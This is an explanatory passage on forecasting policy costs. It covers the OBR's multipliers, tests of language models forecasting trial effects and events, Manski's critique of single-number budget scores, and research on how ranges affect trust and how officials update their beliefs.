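A committee with a wider range of views would make shared errors easier to see, since the public would learn which multipliers its members disagreed about. It wouldn't by itself make the forecast more accurate. Ruth Curtice, who runs the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, pointed out to the committee that the OBR has on average been too optimistic about the economy. Her point counts against the critics in 2025, when higher multipliers would have raised a growth forecast that was already too high, but not for the years after 2010, when they would have lowered the forecasts.

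### Why one year of growth can't settle it

The forecast of 2 percent for 2025 had two parts, roughly 1.4 percent without the Budget and 0.6 from the Budget. Only the total has an actual figure to compare with, and more than one pair of numbers fits it:

- If the Budget added nothing, growth without it was 1.4 percent, as forecast.
- If the Budget added 0.6 points, growth without it was 0.8 percent.
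- If the multipliers should have been half as large again, the Budget added 0.9 points and growth without it was 0.5 percent.

The OBR has several reasons to think that growth without the Budget would have been weaker than it forecast. US trade policy may have done more harm than the OBR expected, energy prices rose, and a shutdown at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cut production. The OBR may also have counted part of the Budget's effect twice, because departments were already spending some of the money when it made the forecast.

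The result still favours the OBR a little, because these other causes must have produced a shortfall of 0.9 points if the critics are right, but only 0.6 if the OBR's multipliers are right. How strongly it favours the OBR depends on how large such surprises usually are. Suppose they average zero and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point (an invented figure). A shortfall of 0.6 points is then only about 1.25 times as likely as one of 0.9, so the result should barely change the mind of anyone who already had a firm view.

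The growth figure is also provisional. Statisticians revise it for years, and the OBR had to use growth in calendar year 2025 to evaluate a Budget whose largest effect falls in the financial year that ended in March 2026. The OBR plans to repeat the evaluation as more years of data arrive. The new data will help it estimate the size of the initial effect, but the critics mainly dispute how fast the effect fades. To test that, analysts will have to estimate what output would have been in 2029–30 without a Budget passed five years earlier, which will require a model that includes a multiplier.

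## AI forecasts of the effects of interventions

Randomised trials avoid much of this problem. Researchers randomly assign people to an intervention or a control group, and the control group shows roughly what would have happened without the intervention. The difference in outcomes between the groups estimates the treatment effect. Many economists publish a detailed plan before they have results, so a forecaster can predict the effect from the plan and check the prediction when the paper comes out. Eva Vivalt ran this test on language models in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026).

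### How Vivalt's test worked

1. Vivalt looked for studies with a plan in one of two public registries and with results that first appeared in 2026. The search found 100 candidates, of which 39 had a detailed enough plan and no earlier public results.
2. One model, Claude Opus 5, read the plans without the papers and wrote forecasting questions. Another, GPT-6 Astra, checked them. This produced 14,103 questions. One asked by how many percentage points a set of pricing offers would change the probability that a visitor to a shop bought something.
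3. Vivalt matched the questions to the results in the papers. Papers report only some of what their plans mention, so just 5,307 questions had a match. Results that Vivalt couldn't convert to a common unit dropped out, as did poor matches, which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The reviewers who judged the matches could not see the forecasts.
4. A model may have read a paper's results during training. Each model has a cutoff, the date at which its training data end, and Vivalt tested it only on papers that came out later. Any paper whose findings had surfaced earlier was out, even if the only trace was a seminar abstract.
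5. Each model received the plan and the questions, with no web access or other tools. It returned an average forecast and several percentiles. The 10th and 90th percentiles form an 80 percent prediction interval.

GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the test, has a cutoff of 30 April 2026, which left 21 papers and 862 questions for it.

Leaked results probably don't explain the findings. Vivalt asked the models to flag any result they already knew. They flagged none in the 39 papers, but flagged some in papers that Vivalt had excluded because of earlier disclosures. Vivalt also removed the papers that each model had forecast best, up to half of the sample, because their results were the most likely to have leaked. The models still did better than a simple benchmark on the remaining papers.

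A few plans included results from small pilot studies. Three papers with such plans account for 611 of Astra's 862 questions, but Vivalt gives every paper equal weight, so they make up a seventh of the score. Excluding them slightly increases both Astra's error and the benchmark's.

### How large the errors were

Trials measure outcomes as different as test scores and electricity use, so Vivalt expressed the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much an outcome varies from person to person. Suppose pupils average 500 points on a test with a standard deviation of 100, which usually means about two-thirds of them score between 400 and 600. If tutoring raises the average to 510, its effect is 0.10 standard deviations.

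For a yes-or-no outcome, such as claiming a benefit, the standard deviation depends on the share p who say yes:

standard deviation = √(p × (1 − p))

With take-up of 60 percent it is 0.49, so an effect of 0.10 standard deviations means an increase of about 5 percentage points.

Astra's median absolute error was 0.053 standard deviations, about 5 points on the test or 2.6 percentage points of take-up. Its mean absolute error was nearly twice as large, at 0.098, because the models' forecasts for a few papers were far off. The table gives the mean squared error, which is the square of the root mean square error that CBO uses. All rows cover the same 21 papers.

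| Forecaster | Training cutoff | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | | 0.035 |
| Always zero | | 0.040 |

Every model beat both benchmarks, and Astra's mean squared error was about 40 percent below that of the better benchmark. Apart from GPT-5.1, the models' results are too close to rank reliably with only 21 papers.

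The bottom row also shows how large the effects were, because the error of a forecast that is always zero is the effect itself. The typical effect was √0.040, or 0.20 standard deviations. Astra's typical error, calculated in the same way, was √0.021, or about 0.15, which is nearly three-quarters of the typical effect. Even an error of 0.05 or 0.15 matters because most interventions have small effects.

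Some of this error is sampling error in the trials, which Vivalt estimated from the trials' standard errors. For the 19 papers with the necessary data, subtracting it reduced Astra's mean squared error from 0.024 to 0.015, compared with 0.032 for forecasting the average effect in other papers and 0.038 for forecasting zero effect. After this correction, Astra's typical error was about 60 percent of the typical effect.

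Past trials of the same programme are not a much better guide. In earlier work on 635 studies of development programmes, Vivalt found that a typical result differs by almost 100 percent from the average of similar studies (reported in Wiblin and Harris 2018). In the new paper, Vivalt used part of these data as another benchmark, predicting each study's result from other studies of the same kind of programme and outcome. The mean squared error was 0.095, more than four times Astra's. But the older studies found larger effects, which leave more room for error. After Vivalt scaled the effects down to match the new sample, the error was 0.035, and the remaining gap with Astra could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

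### Intervals that mostly held

For five of the six models, between 74.7 and 82.9 percent of the reported effects fell inside the models' 80 percent intervals. GPT-5.1's intervals were too narrow and covered only 65.3 percent. It was the only model whose coverage differed from 80 percent by more than chance could explain. Official cost estimates can't be checked this way because they don't include ranges.

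Errors also tended to be larger where the intervals were wider, so the width helps to show which forecasts to trust. Part of this requires no knowledge of the intervention. The intervals are for the reported effect, which includes the trial's chance error, and a forecaster can estimate the likely size of that error from the intended number of participants, which a plan usually gives. Coverage of the reported effects therefore doesn't show how well the models judge their uncertainty about the true effects.

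Vivalt also found that if an official picked the most promising tenth of the interventions by their 90th percentile forecast instead of their average forecast, between 21 and 40 percent of the choices would be different.

### Human forecasters and earlier tests

Vivalt argues that where no trial exists, an AI forecast only has to beat what people would otherwise guess. The test did not include human forecasters, so it can't show whether the models beat them. The best evidence on people comes from a separate study, *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025). It covers all 100 projects on a website where researchers invite others to predict their results. The data include 53,298 forecasts, and results for 66 of the projects.

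The average human forecast was a good guide to which effects would be large, but people overestimated the effects. Academics were more accurate than others, though expertise in the field didn't help. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. The intervals from Vivalt's models were more informative than people's confidence, but the two aren't directly comparable, since one is how sure people said they were and the other is the width of a numerical range. DellaVigna and Vivalt suggest shrinking the human forecasts towards zero and giving more weight to people with good records.

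GPT-4 also overestimated effects in the best-known earlier test of AI forecasts, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 play many different kinds of Americans and answer with and without the message or question wording being tested. The difference between the two sets of answers was the forecast effect. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.85. In the final version, which *Nature* published in 2026 with Ashokkumar as lead author, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlation was still high for experiments whose results were not public at the model's training cutoff. It was lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, many of which tested attempts to change behaviour,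 but experts' forecasts had a similar correlation there.

Forecasts can correlate highly with true effects and still be far off in size. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model forecasts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, but every forecast is double the true effect. A campaign could still use these forecasts to choose the best message, but an official who based a cost estimate on them would get a figure twice as high as it should be. GPT-4's forecasts were also systematically too large. Vivalt's test is more relevant to costing because it scores forecasts on the size of the effect.

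Tests on published experiments call for more caution, because the model may have been trained on the results. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that GPT-4 chose the right outcome for about 78 percent of 319 published field experiments. The model did worse on studies of gender and on studies conducted outside Western countries.

### Forecasting events

Other research asks AI systems what will happen in the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) is the main comparison with people. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. ForecastBench asks for the probability of events that have not yet happened, so the answers cannot have leaked to the models. Its questions come from prediction markets and from databases of figures such as share prices.

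Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, combines forecasts from several models that search for news. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. A test of whether it was less accurate overall than the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is no evidence of a difference. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15, so there is somewhat more reason to suspect that they were less accurate.

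The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical method to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions later. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that this compares AI with superforecasters' past performance rather than with superforecasters competing now. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

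Another weakness of the market questions is that entrants receive the market price along with each question. Dominus (2026), on a forecasting forum, compared the entrants' scores with that price. Of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the price. None beat it by more than chance would produce in so many comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Parity between those two on these questions may therefore mean that both are about as good as copying the market, which isn't possible when forecasting the cost of a proposed benefit, because that has no market price.

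More importantly, these questions are about outcomes rather than the effects of policies. A system might correctly give a 90 percent probability that unemployment will stay below 5 percent next year and still be unable to predict how much a training programme would reduce it.

Accuracy in forecasting events also varies by topic. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models from 2025 or earlier on 150 yes-or-no questions, 25 on each of six topics. GPT-5 got 84 percent right on geopolitics, but 56 percent on finance and 52 percent on sport, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. With 25 questions per topic, one answer changes a score by 4 percentage points, so only large gaps are informative.

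Karkar and Chopra then gave the models news articles from before each question's date. GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance rose from 40 to 68 percent, while DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment fell from 68 to 40 percent. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150 percent by the end of June 2025. Without the news, a model correctly answered no with high confidence, but it answered yes after reading headlines that such a rise was likely. An AI policy adviser with web access would read many headlines like these, because newspapers report far more proposals than parliaments pass. Cassi's ranking suggests that newer systems may handle news better.

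### Policy changes on a social media platform

In one recent test, researchers asked models about the effects of a company's policies rather than a government's. The Chinese social media platform Weibo lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied five changes Weibo made to its rules between November 2023 and October 2025. In one of these changes, Weibo started paying 5 to 50 yuan for each approved correction.

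The models read about each change and saw data from before it. They then forecast whether four measures, such as the number of corrections submitted, would rise, fall or stay about the same, over the first two weeks and over the second and third months. This gave 40 questions. To score the forecasts, the team used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without the change, and counted a measure as having risen or fallen if it differed from that estimate by more than 20 percent.

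On 40 questions about what happened after five rule changes on a platform, GPT-6 Astra got 66.7 percent right. Twelve human forecasters averaged 50.0 percent, the other three models scored between 39 and 53 percent, and random guessing would get a third. Astra's lead is encouraging, but the answers to the eight questions about each rule change probably depend on each other, so the sample is closer to five cases than to 40. Astra's training cutoff also falls after all five changes, so it may have read accounts of what followed. Fan and colleagues don't claim that the rule changes caused the differences they measured, since other events on the platform could have contributed.

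The models did much worse when the task was to predict how activity would develop day by day. They used data from the first 10 or 30 days after each change to set the parameters of a simulation, which forecast the next 20 or 60 days. For each model and measure, the average correlation between forecast and actual daily activity was close to zero, between −0.10 and 0.16. Budget offices also need to know more than the direction of an effect, as the retention credit showed.

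### When more capable models do worse

Better models may do worse on problems like the retention credit, where claims grew very fast until the IRS suddenly stopped processing them. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) studied forecasts of series like this, which grow faster and faster and may then break from that trend. They asked up to 30 models for ranges and scored the whole range with a rule that penalises forecasts for being too wide or in the wrong place. They calculated the correlation between a model's general ability, as measured by other benchmarks, and its accuracy. A correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable model always forecasts better, and −1 that it always forecasts worse.

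For 1,339 records of measles seasons in US states from 1928 to 1962, the correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.42 sixteen weeks ahead. It was −0.62 for simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined, but +0.61 for series that grew in a straight line and then dropped in the same way, so the drop alone doesn't cause the problem. The more capable models recognised the accelerating growth and extended it. This raised the top of their ranges but not the bottom, so the top was far too high when growth stopped.

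Telling the models what the numbers represented sometimes helped. It reversed the pattern for COVID-19 cases but made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models could identify nearly all the historical episodes when asked. In a forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its central forecast was about seven million times too high.

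Yes-or-no scoring hides this weakness. In a simulated strategy game, more capable models were better at predicting whether a quantity would pass a threshold (+0.45) but worse at forecasting a range for the same quantity at the longest horizon (−0.42). ForecastBench had only yes-or-no questions in July 2026, so its finding of parity doesn't rule out this weakness. The institute that runs it, where Merrill and colleagues work, planned to add questions about ranges.

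Merrill and colleagues claim in their subtitle that more capable models do worse "when it matters most", but their evidence is narrower. The pattern did not appear for influenza, which grew less explosively. They chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation episodes because the growth trend had broken, though they did not choose the measles data this way. The most capable model they tested was Claude Opus 4.6, and in most of the experiments the models could use only minimal reasoning. More reasoning made the pattern stronger in the strategy game, but nobody has published the same test for GPT-6 Astra.

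These results are compatible with the good coverage in Vivalt's test, because the two tests involve different kinds of quantities. The cost of an open-ended tax credit can grow exponentially, at least for a few years, while the effect of a trial can't and is usually a fraction of a standard deviation. Using 80 percent coverage on trials as a guide to an AI system's range for a new credit assumes that the calibration carries over, and the measles results are a reason to doubt that.

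### From a trial to a national budget

Vivalt did not ask for a budget total in any of the questions. The invented benefit of £1,000 a year can again illustrate how much of a costing a forecast of a treatment effect would supply. Officials expect a million families to be eligible and 60 percent of them to take up the benefit. The government now plans to write to every family about it, and an AI system forecasts that the letters will raise take-up by 0.10 standard deviations, or 4.9 percentage points.

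extra cost = 1,000,000 × 4.9 percent × £1,000 = £49 million

If the system's error is 0.053 standard deviations, Astra's median error in the trials, its forecast of the cost of the letters will be off by about £26 million. With the mean error of 0.098, it will be off by about £48 million, almost as much as the forecast cost.

Errors in the other inputs can distort a forecast more. In the earlier example, the mistake about the number of families added £60 million to the forecast and the mistake about basic take-up removed £135 million. A trial of letters doesn't measure either input for the whole population, so officials have to take both from surveys and administrative records.

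A national policy can also have a different effect from a trial of the same idea. *How Do Policymakers Update* notes that pilots run by charities often have larger but more uncertain effects, and that programmes often do worse when governments expand them. Trials also leave most of the economy unchanged. Coaching a few hundred jobseekers will help some of them find work sooner without changing wages, but a million coached jobseekers will compete for the same vacancies. A control group in the same labour market may then do worse because of the programme, and the comparison will exaggerate its benefit.

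Large policies also attract people who would ignore a small trial, such as the promoters of the retention credit. In a trial, the researchers usually define the intervention and keep to it, whereas agencies reinterpret laws and parliaments amend them.

The sample also favours the forecasters. Vivalt kept only registrations with enough detail, and studies with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast. Only about a tenth of the original questions remained in the final sample; most of the others were dropped because the papers had no matching result. Bills often leave the details to a department, so an AI system estimating a bill's cost would have less information than a well-written trial plan provides.

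Two of the 36 papers come closer to national policy. One studies restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food stamps and the other school phone bans. Both compare places that changed their rules with places that didn't, rather than running a randomised trial. Two papers are too few to show whether the models forecast real policies as well as they forecast trials, and even these measure effects on behaviour, not costs to the government.

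The results do support a more limited use, in which an AI forecast with a range could serve as a second opinion on a costing's assumptions about behaviour, especially where no trial exists. Analysts often take these assumptions from a handful of old studies, as with the elasticities in CBO's first health insurance model. AI forecasts would not replace the baseline projection. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found no established evidence that language models extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialised forecasting models. In one study it cites, removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy the same or improved it.

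A direct test would ask AI systems to estimate the cost of a new law, with a range, and compare their answers with the official cost estimate and the eventual cost. Past laws are of little use because a current model's training data probably includes their eventual costs. The test needs laws that pass after a model's training cutoff and whose costs are reported separately in the accounts. Few such laws pass each year, and their costs can take years to settle, as the retention credit's did.

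## How decision makers read precise numbers and ranges

A well-calibrated range is of little use if decision makers ignore it. Budget offices usually give legislators a single number, partly because many officials believe legislators want one. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) argues that this practice misleads legislators.

### Incredible certitude

Manski argues that every conclusion depends on both data and assumptions. With the same data, stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions. An analyst who needs a single number can always get one by assuming enough. Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for firm predictions that rest on poorly supported assumptions.

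His main example is CBO's score of the Affordable Care Act. In March 2010 Elmendorf wrote to the Speaker of the House that the legislation would reduce deficits by $138 billion over 2010–2019. He expressed no uncertainty about that figure in the 25-page letter. For the following decade, CBO gave only a broad range, a reduction of 0.25 to 0.5 percent of GDP. It explained that changes in people's health, their insurance and the way doctors practise could all be very hard to predict. Manski objected that these changes could begin soon after the law passed, so it made no sense for the uncertainty to start in year eleven.

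The $138 billion saving was small compared with the amounts it was calculated from. CBO expected the law's insurance provisions to cost $940 billion over the ten years. If they had cost 15 percent more and everything else had gone as forecast, the saving would have disappeared. CBO's forecast of the 2016 subsidies was off by more than 15 percent, though in that case the subsidies cost less than forecast.

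Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, published his own estimate that the law would increase deficits by $562 billion, also without a range. The two figures were $700 billion apart because he rejected some of CBO's assumptions, not because he found a mistake in its arithmetic. Manski calls this kind of disagreement "dueling certitudes".

Manski gives an older example from US drug policy. In 1994 RAND estimated that reducing American cocaine consumption by 1 percent would cost $783 million through controls in the countries that produce cocaine, but only $34 million through treatment. The Institute for Defense Analyses, another research organisation, concluded that action against the trade in those countries could achieve the same reduction for a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The White House drug policy director cited the RAND study to Congress in support of treatment, and the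 chairman of a House subcommittee cited the institute's study in support of interdiction. A National Research Council committee, which he chaired, found that neither study was a persuasive basis for policy. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) makes the same complaint about the American debate on climate change.

Manski proposes that CBO produce a low and a high score for each bill, using different plausible assumptions. He and Daniel Nagin used this kind of analysis in a 1998 study of young offenders in Utah, which showed readers how the results depended on assumptions about how judges chose sentences. Without any such assumption, the data supported only weak conclusions about whether confinement reduced reoffending. The data suggested that confining everyone would increase crime if judges chose whichever sentence made reoffending least likely, but reduce it if they confined the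 highest-risk offenders.

A low and a high score would not be a prediction interval, because nobody would have stated how likely the outcome was to fall between them. The range would also depend on which assumptions the analysts thought plausible. The outcome could fall outside that range. In the TRIM2 experiment, some of the recorded changes fell outside the range of every version.

### One number for the budget rules

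Defenders of single-number estimates usually say the law requires them. Benjamin Page, a CBO analyst, wrote in 2005 that a cost estimate must by its nature be a point estimate. But Manski thinks the 1974 Budget Act lets CBO publish measures of uncertainty, and he notes that the scoring guidelines can change if the budget committees, CBO and the White House budget office all agree. If Congress needs a point estimate for official purposes, a convention could set which point in the range to use.

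That would satisfy the rules but not fix their main weakness. Suppose that a bill may not add to the deficit, and that CBO's errors for such bills are unbiased and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $50 billion (an invented figure). A bill that CBO scores as saving $1 billion has a 51 percent chance of saving money, and one that it scores as costing $1 billion has a 49 percent chance. The rule allows only the first. A range would show legislators that the two bills are practically the same, but they would still need a rule for deciding which could pass.

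Sponsors have a strong incentive to adjust a bill until its score fits. Throughout the debate on the Affordable Care Act, members of Congress and journalists followed CBO's scores of the competing committee bills. Manski cites a New York Times article on how critical the scoring was in shaping the law. The article reported that the President "got almost exactly what he wanted" with the final score, and it did not question the $940 billion or $138 billion figures.

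Adjusting a bill until its CBO score meets a target probably makes the score less reliable. Sponsors keep the changes that score well, including some whose savings CBO has overestimated. This adds to the bias that arises when Congress passes the bills that look cheapest. The UK's fiscal rules create a similar incentive because they set a fixed limit for a forecast several years ahead, and slightly different growth assumptions can give a Chancellor billions more to spend.

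Holtz-Eakin told Manski that Congress would be "highly displeased" to receive ranges. Officials who share this view make two arguments. The first is that legislators can't cope with uncertainty. Manski illustrates this with a story, which he says may not be true, that President Lyndon Johnson told an economist who gave him a range, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." The second is that members of Congress have conflicting aims, so better information may not lead to better decisions. Each party could quote the end of the range that suited it. Manski accepts that this is possible, but he sees nothing in the theory to show that single numbers work better.

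Both arguments could be tested, but Manski wrote on the economics site VoxEU that he knew of no systematic research on the question, only anecdotes. British practice does at least show that governments can publish ranges. The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as fan charts, which show a range of outcomes and their probabilities, since 1996. Government departments must state upper and lower bounds for the costs and benefits of proposed laws. The Treasury still gives Parliament point estimates for Budget measures.

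### Precise figures as a sign of confidence

Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, found that a precise price such as $29.75 pulled people's estimates towards it more strongly than a round one such as $30, but only when the figure was relevant to the task and came from a person. Their explanation is that people assume a speaker who gives exact details has a reason to do so.

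Daniel Oppenheimer and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, suggested that people also take precision as a sign of confidence, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. In one experiment, participants received suggestions such as "$60" or "$63" from members of an audience, then chose which of those people would advise them in later rounds. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reported that participants preferred those who had given more precise figures. Oppenheimer warned that the advantage might not last, because people can become more sceptical of someone who was confident and wrong.

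Readers can reasonably take a precise number as a sign of confidence when a person chose the digits. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people who gave more precise estimates tended to be more accurate and more confident. But a computer model can print a cost to the nearest dollar even when its assumptions are poor. The "138" in CBO's score reflected how the office reports its results, so readers would have been wrong to take it as a sign of confidence.

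Some people react in the opposite way. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who scored low on a test of reflective thinking took a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who scored high tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed to justify certainty. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* also notes that precision may suggest expertise unless it seems unwarranted. Experienced officials may therefore be less impressed by exact figures than most people, but these experiments didn't test officials.

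### What ranges and caveats do to trust

Many forecasters worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. The best-known test of this, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only the official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work in the UK. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third said instead that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

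People then rated their trust in the number from 1 to 7. The average was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. The difference between the first two could be due to chance.

The table combines the results of four online experiments. It gives the change, in standard deviations, compared with a text that did not mention uncertainty.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Verbal caveat |
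|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website in October 2019, 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment answered a short survey. Some had read that the rate was 3.9 percent, some that it was "an estimated 3.9 percent", and some that it was an estimated 3.9 percent, between 3.7 and 4.1. The range made the figure seem slightly less certain (0.19 standard deviations) and had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians. The word "estimated" had no significant effect on either.

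A small loss of trust in the number is reasonable, because a number with a wide margin of error deserves less trust than an exact one. More worryingly, people hardly noticed how wide the range was. In the second experiment, halving or doubling its width made no significant difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review of the research, adds that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones. An office that published ranges that were too narrow might therefore keep the public's trust until somebody checked how often the outcomes fell inside them.

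The main results held up in a larger study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, with or without a range of 10 to 34 percent. The range slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source, while a vague caveat could reduce both. A second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, found that ranges had the same small effect for projections of future deaths. Such projections are closer to budget forecasts than the subjects of most of the earlier experiments, which were facts that somebody could in principle have measured.

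Other studies have found mixed effects on trust. Kerr and colleagues cite one in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered people's general trust in scientists, and another in which warning people that a GDP figure would probably be revised did not affect their trust in its source. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting a lack of consensus lowered it slightly, by 0.12.

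Prior beliefs may explain some of the disagreement. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people's attitudes to immigration affected how much they trusted migration figures, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, concluded that the reaction depends on whether the evidence fits what people already believe. They had expected people to trust uncertain evidence less when it supported their own view. If that expectation holds for politicians, a range might irritate members of Congress most when the point estimate favours their side.

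The latest summary, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source across 28 studies, 23 of which showed no effect individually. Most of the studies used invented situations without a real communicator. There is good evidence that an office can publish a range without losing the public's trust, at least on first reading, but these studies provide little evidence on whether ranges help people make better decisions.

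Researchers know even less about how decision makers read labels like the OBR's uncertainty ratings, which describe the quality of the evidence behind a number. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* notes that most studies have tested ranges around a figure rather than deeper, more subjective doubts about the evidence.

### How officials weigh new evidence

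The most detailed experiment on officials is Vivalt and Coville's *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023). They interviewed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers (government programme officers, evaluation specialists and mid-level ministry staff), and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies.

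The experiment compared these people with someone who combines old beliefs and new evidence correctly, following Bayes' rule:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = variance of the old belief ÷ (variance of the old belief + variance of the study result)

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 points, with a variance of 1, and a study finds 5 points. If the study's variance is also 1, the weight on the study, k, is 0.5 and the new estimate should be 3.5. If the study's variance is 4, k is 0.2 and the new estimate should be 2.6. An official who ignores the confidence interval will give the same estimate in both cases.

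Vivalt and Coville asked people to spread probabilities over a programme's possible effects on enrolment, then asked again after showing them two hypothetical study results with a narrow interval, a wide one or none. Policymakers initially expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain, although they knew less about the programmes. Everyone tended to change their estimates more in response to good news than bad, and paid too little attention to the width of the intervals. After six typical studies, someone who updated this way would expect an effect of 4.5 points when the evidence justified 4.1, and their 95 percent interval would be 2.2 points wide when it should be 3.2.

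The evidence for the good-news result is stronger than for the interval result, which was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The answers were also noisy. Only 55 percent of the values of k fell between 0 and 1, as they should when someone's updated belief lies between their old belief and the new result.

Another part of the same experiment suggests that officials do notice wide intervals when they allocate money. In it, 308 people divided a small sum between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wider intervals for cash transfers gave 8.4 percentage points less to the transfers and 5.7 points more to research. Seeing larger effects raised the share for cash transfers by 7.1 points. So officials may use intervals to decide how cautious to be, even if they don't adjust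 their beliefs as much as they should.

People updated their beliefs more closely in line with Bayes' rule when they saw the number of participants in a study instead of a confidence interval. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports consistent findings from experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay for the results of evaluations, changed their beliefs when they learned them, and valued studies with larger samples more. A budget office can't easily convey uncertainty through sample size, because the main uncertainty in a cost estimate usually has nothing to do with it.

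Vivalt and Coville cite other experiments that had some success in improving how officials use evidence. Banuri and colleagues encouraged discussion, Mehmood and colleagues trained policymakers in econometrics, and Toma and Bell gave them decision aids. All this work is about how officials read programme evaluations, when no one's bill depends on the result. A legislator reading a bill's score may be better informed than a mayor reading a study, but also has more reason to prefer a particular number.

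### How people judge an AI system's answers

People who use an AI policy adviser have to judge from its writing how far to trust it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this, with 301 Americans and three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini. Participants read a model's answer to an exam or trivia question, with its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

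The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, the internal probability it assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. They measured how often a correct answer received a higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the people between 0.59 and 0.60. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability, most of which did not reach the reader.

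In a second experiment, 179 people saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. Their confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although length did not indicate accuracy. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Long explanations did not help people recognise wrong answers (0.54, compared with 0.57 for no explanation).

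Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an honest model by keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's confidence became better calibrated, but their own answers did not become more accurate. Across the exam questions, they had agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33 percent of cases and the model would have been right in 39 percent, which suggests that knowing an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if the reader has no better source.

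Budget analysts have more expertise than these participants, so they may be better at spotting a poor estimate. But a cost estimate is harder to check than a trivia answer, and a long account of the method could make it look more reliable than it is. In Vivalt's test of trial forecasts, the newer models produced 80 percent intervals that mostly contained the actual results, but the models were prompted for percentiles, and the test did not cover how anyone used the answers.

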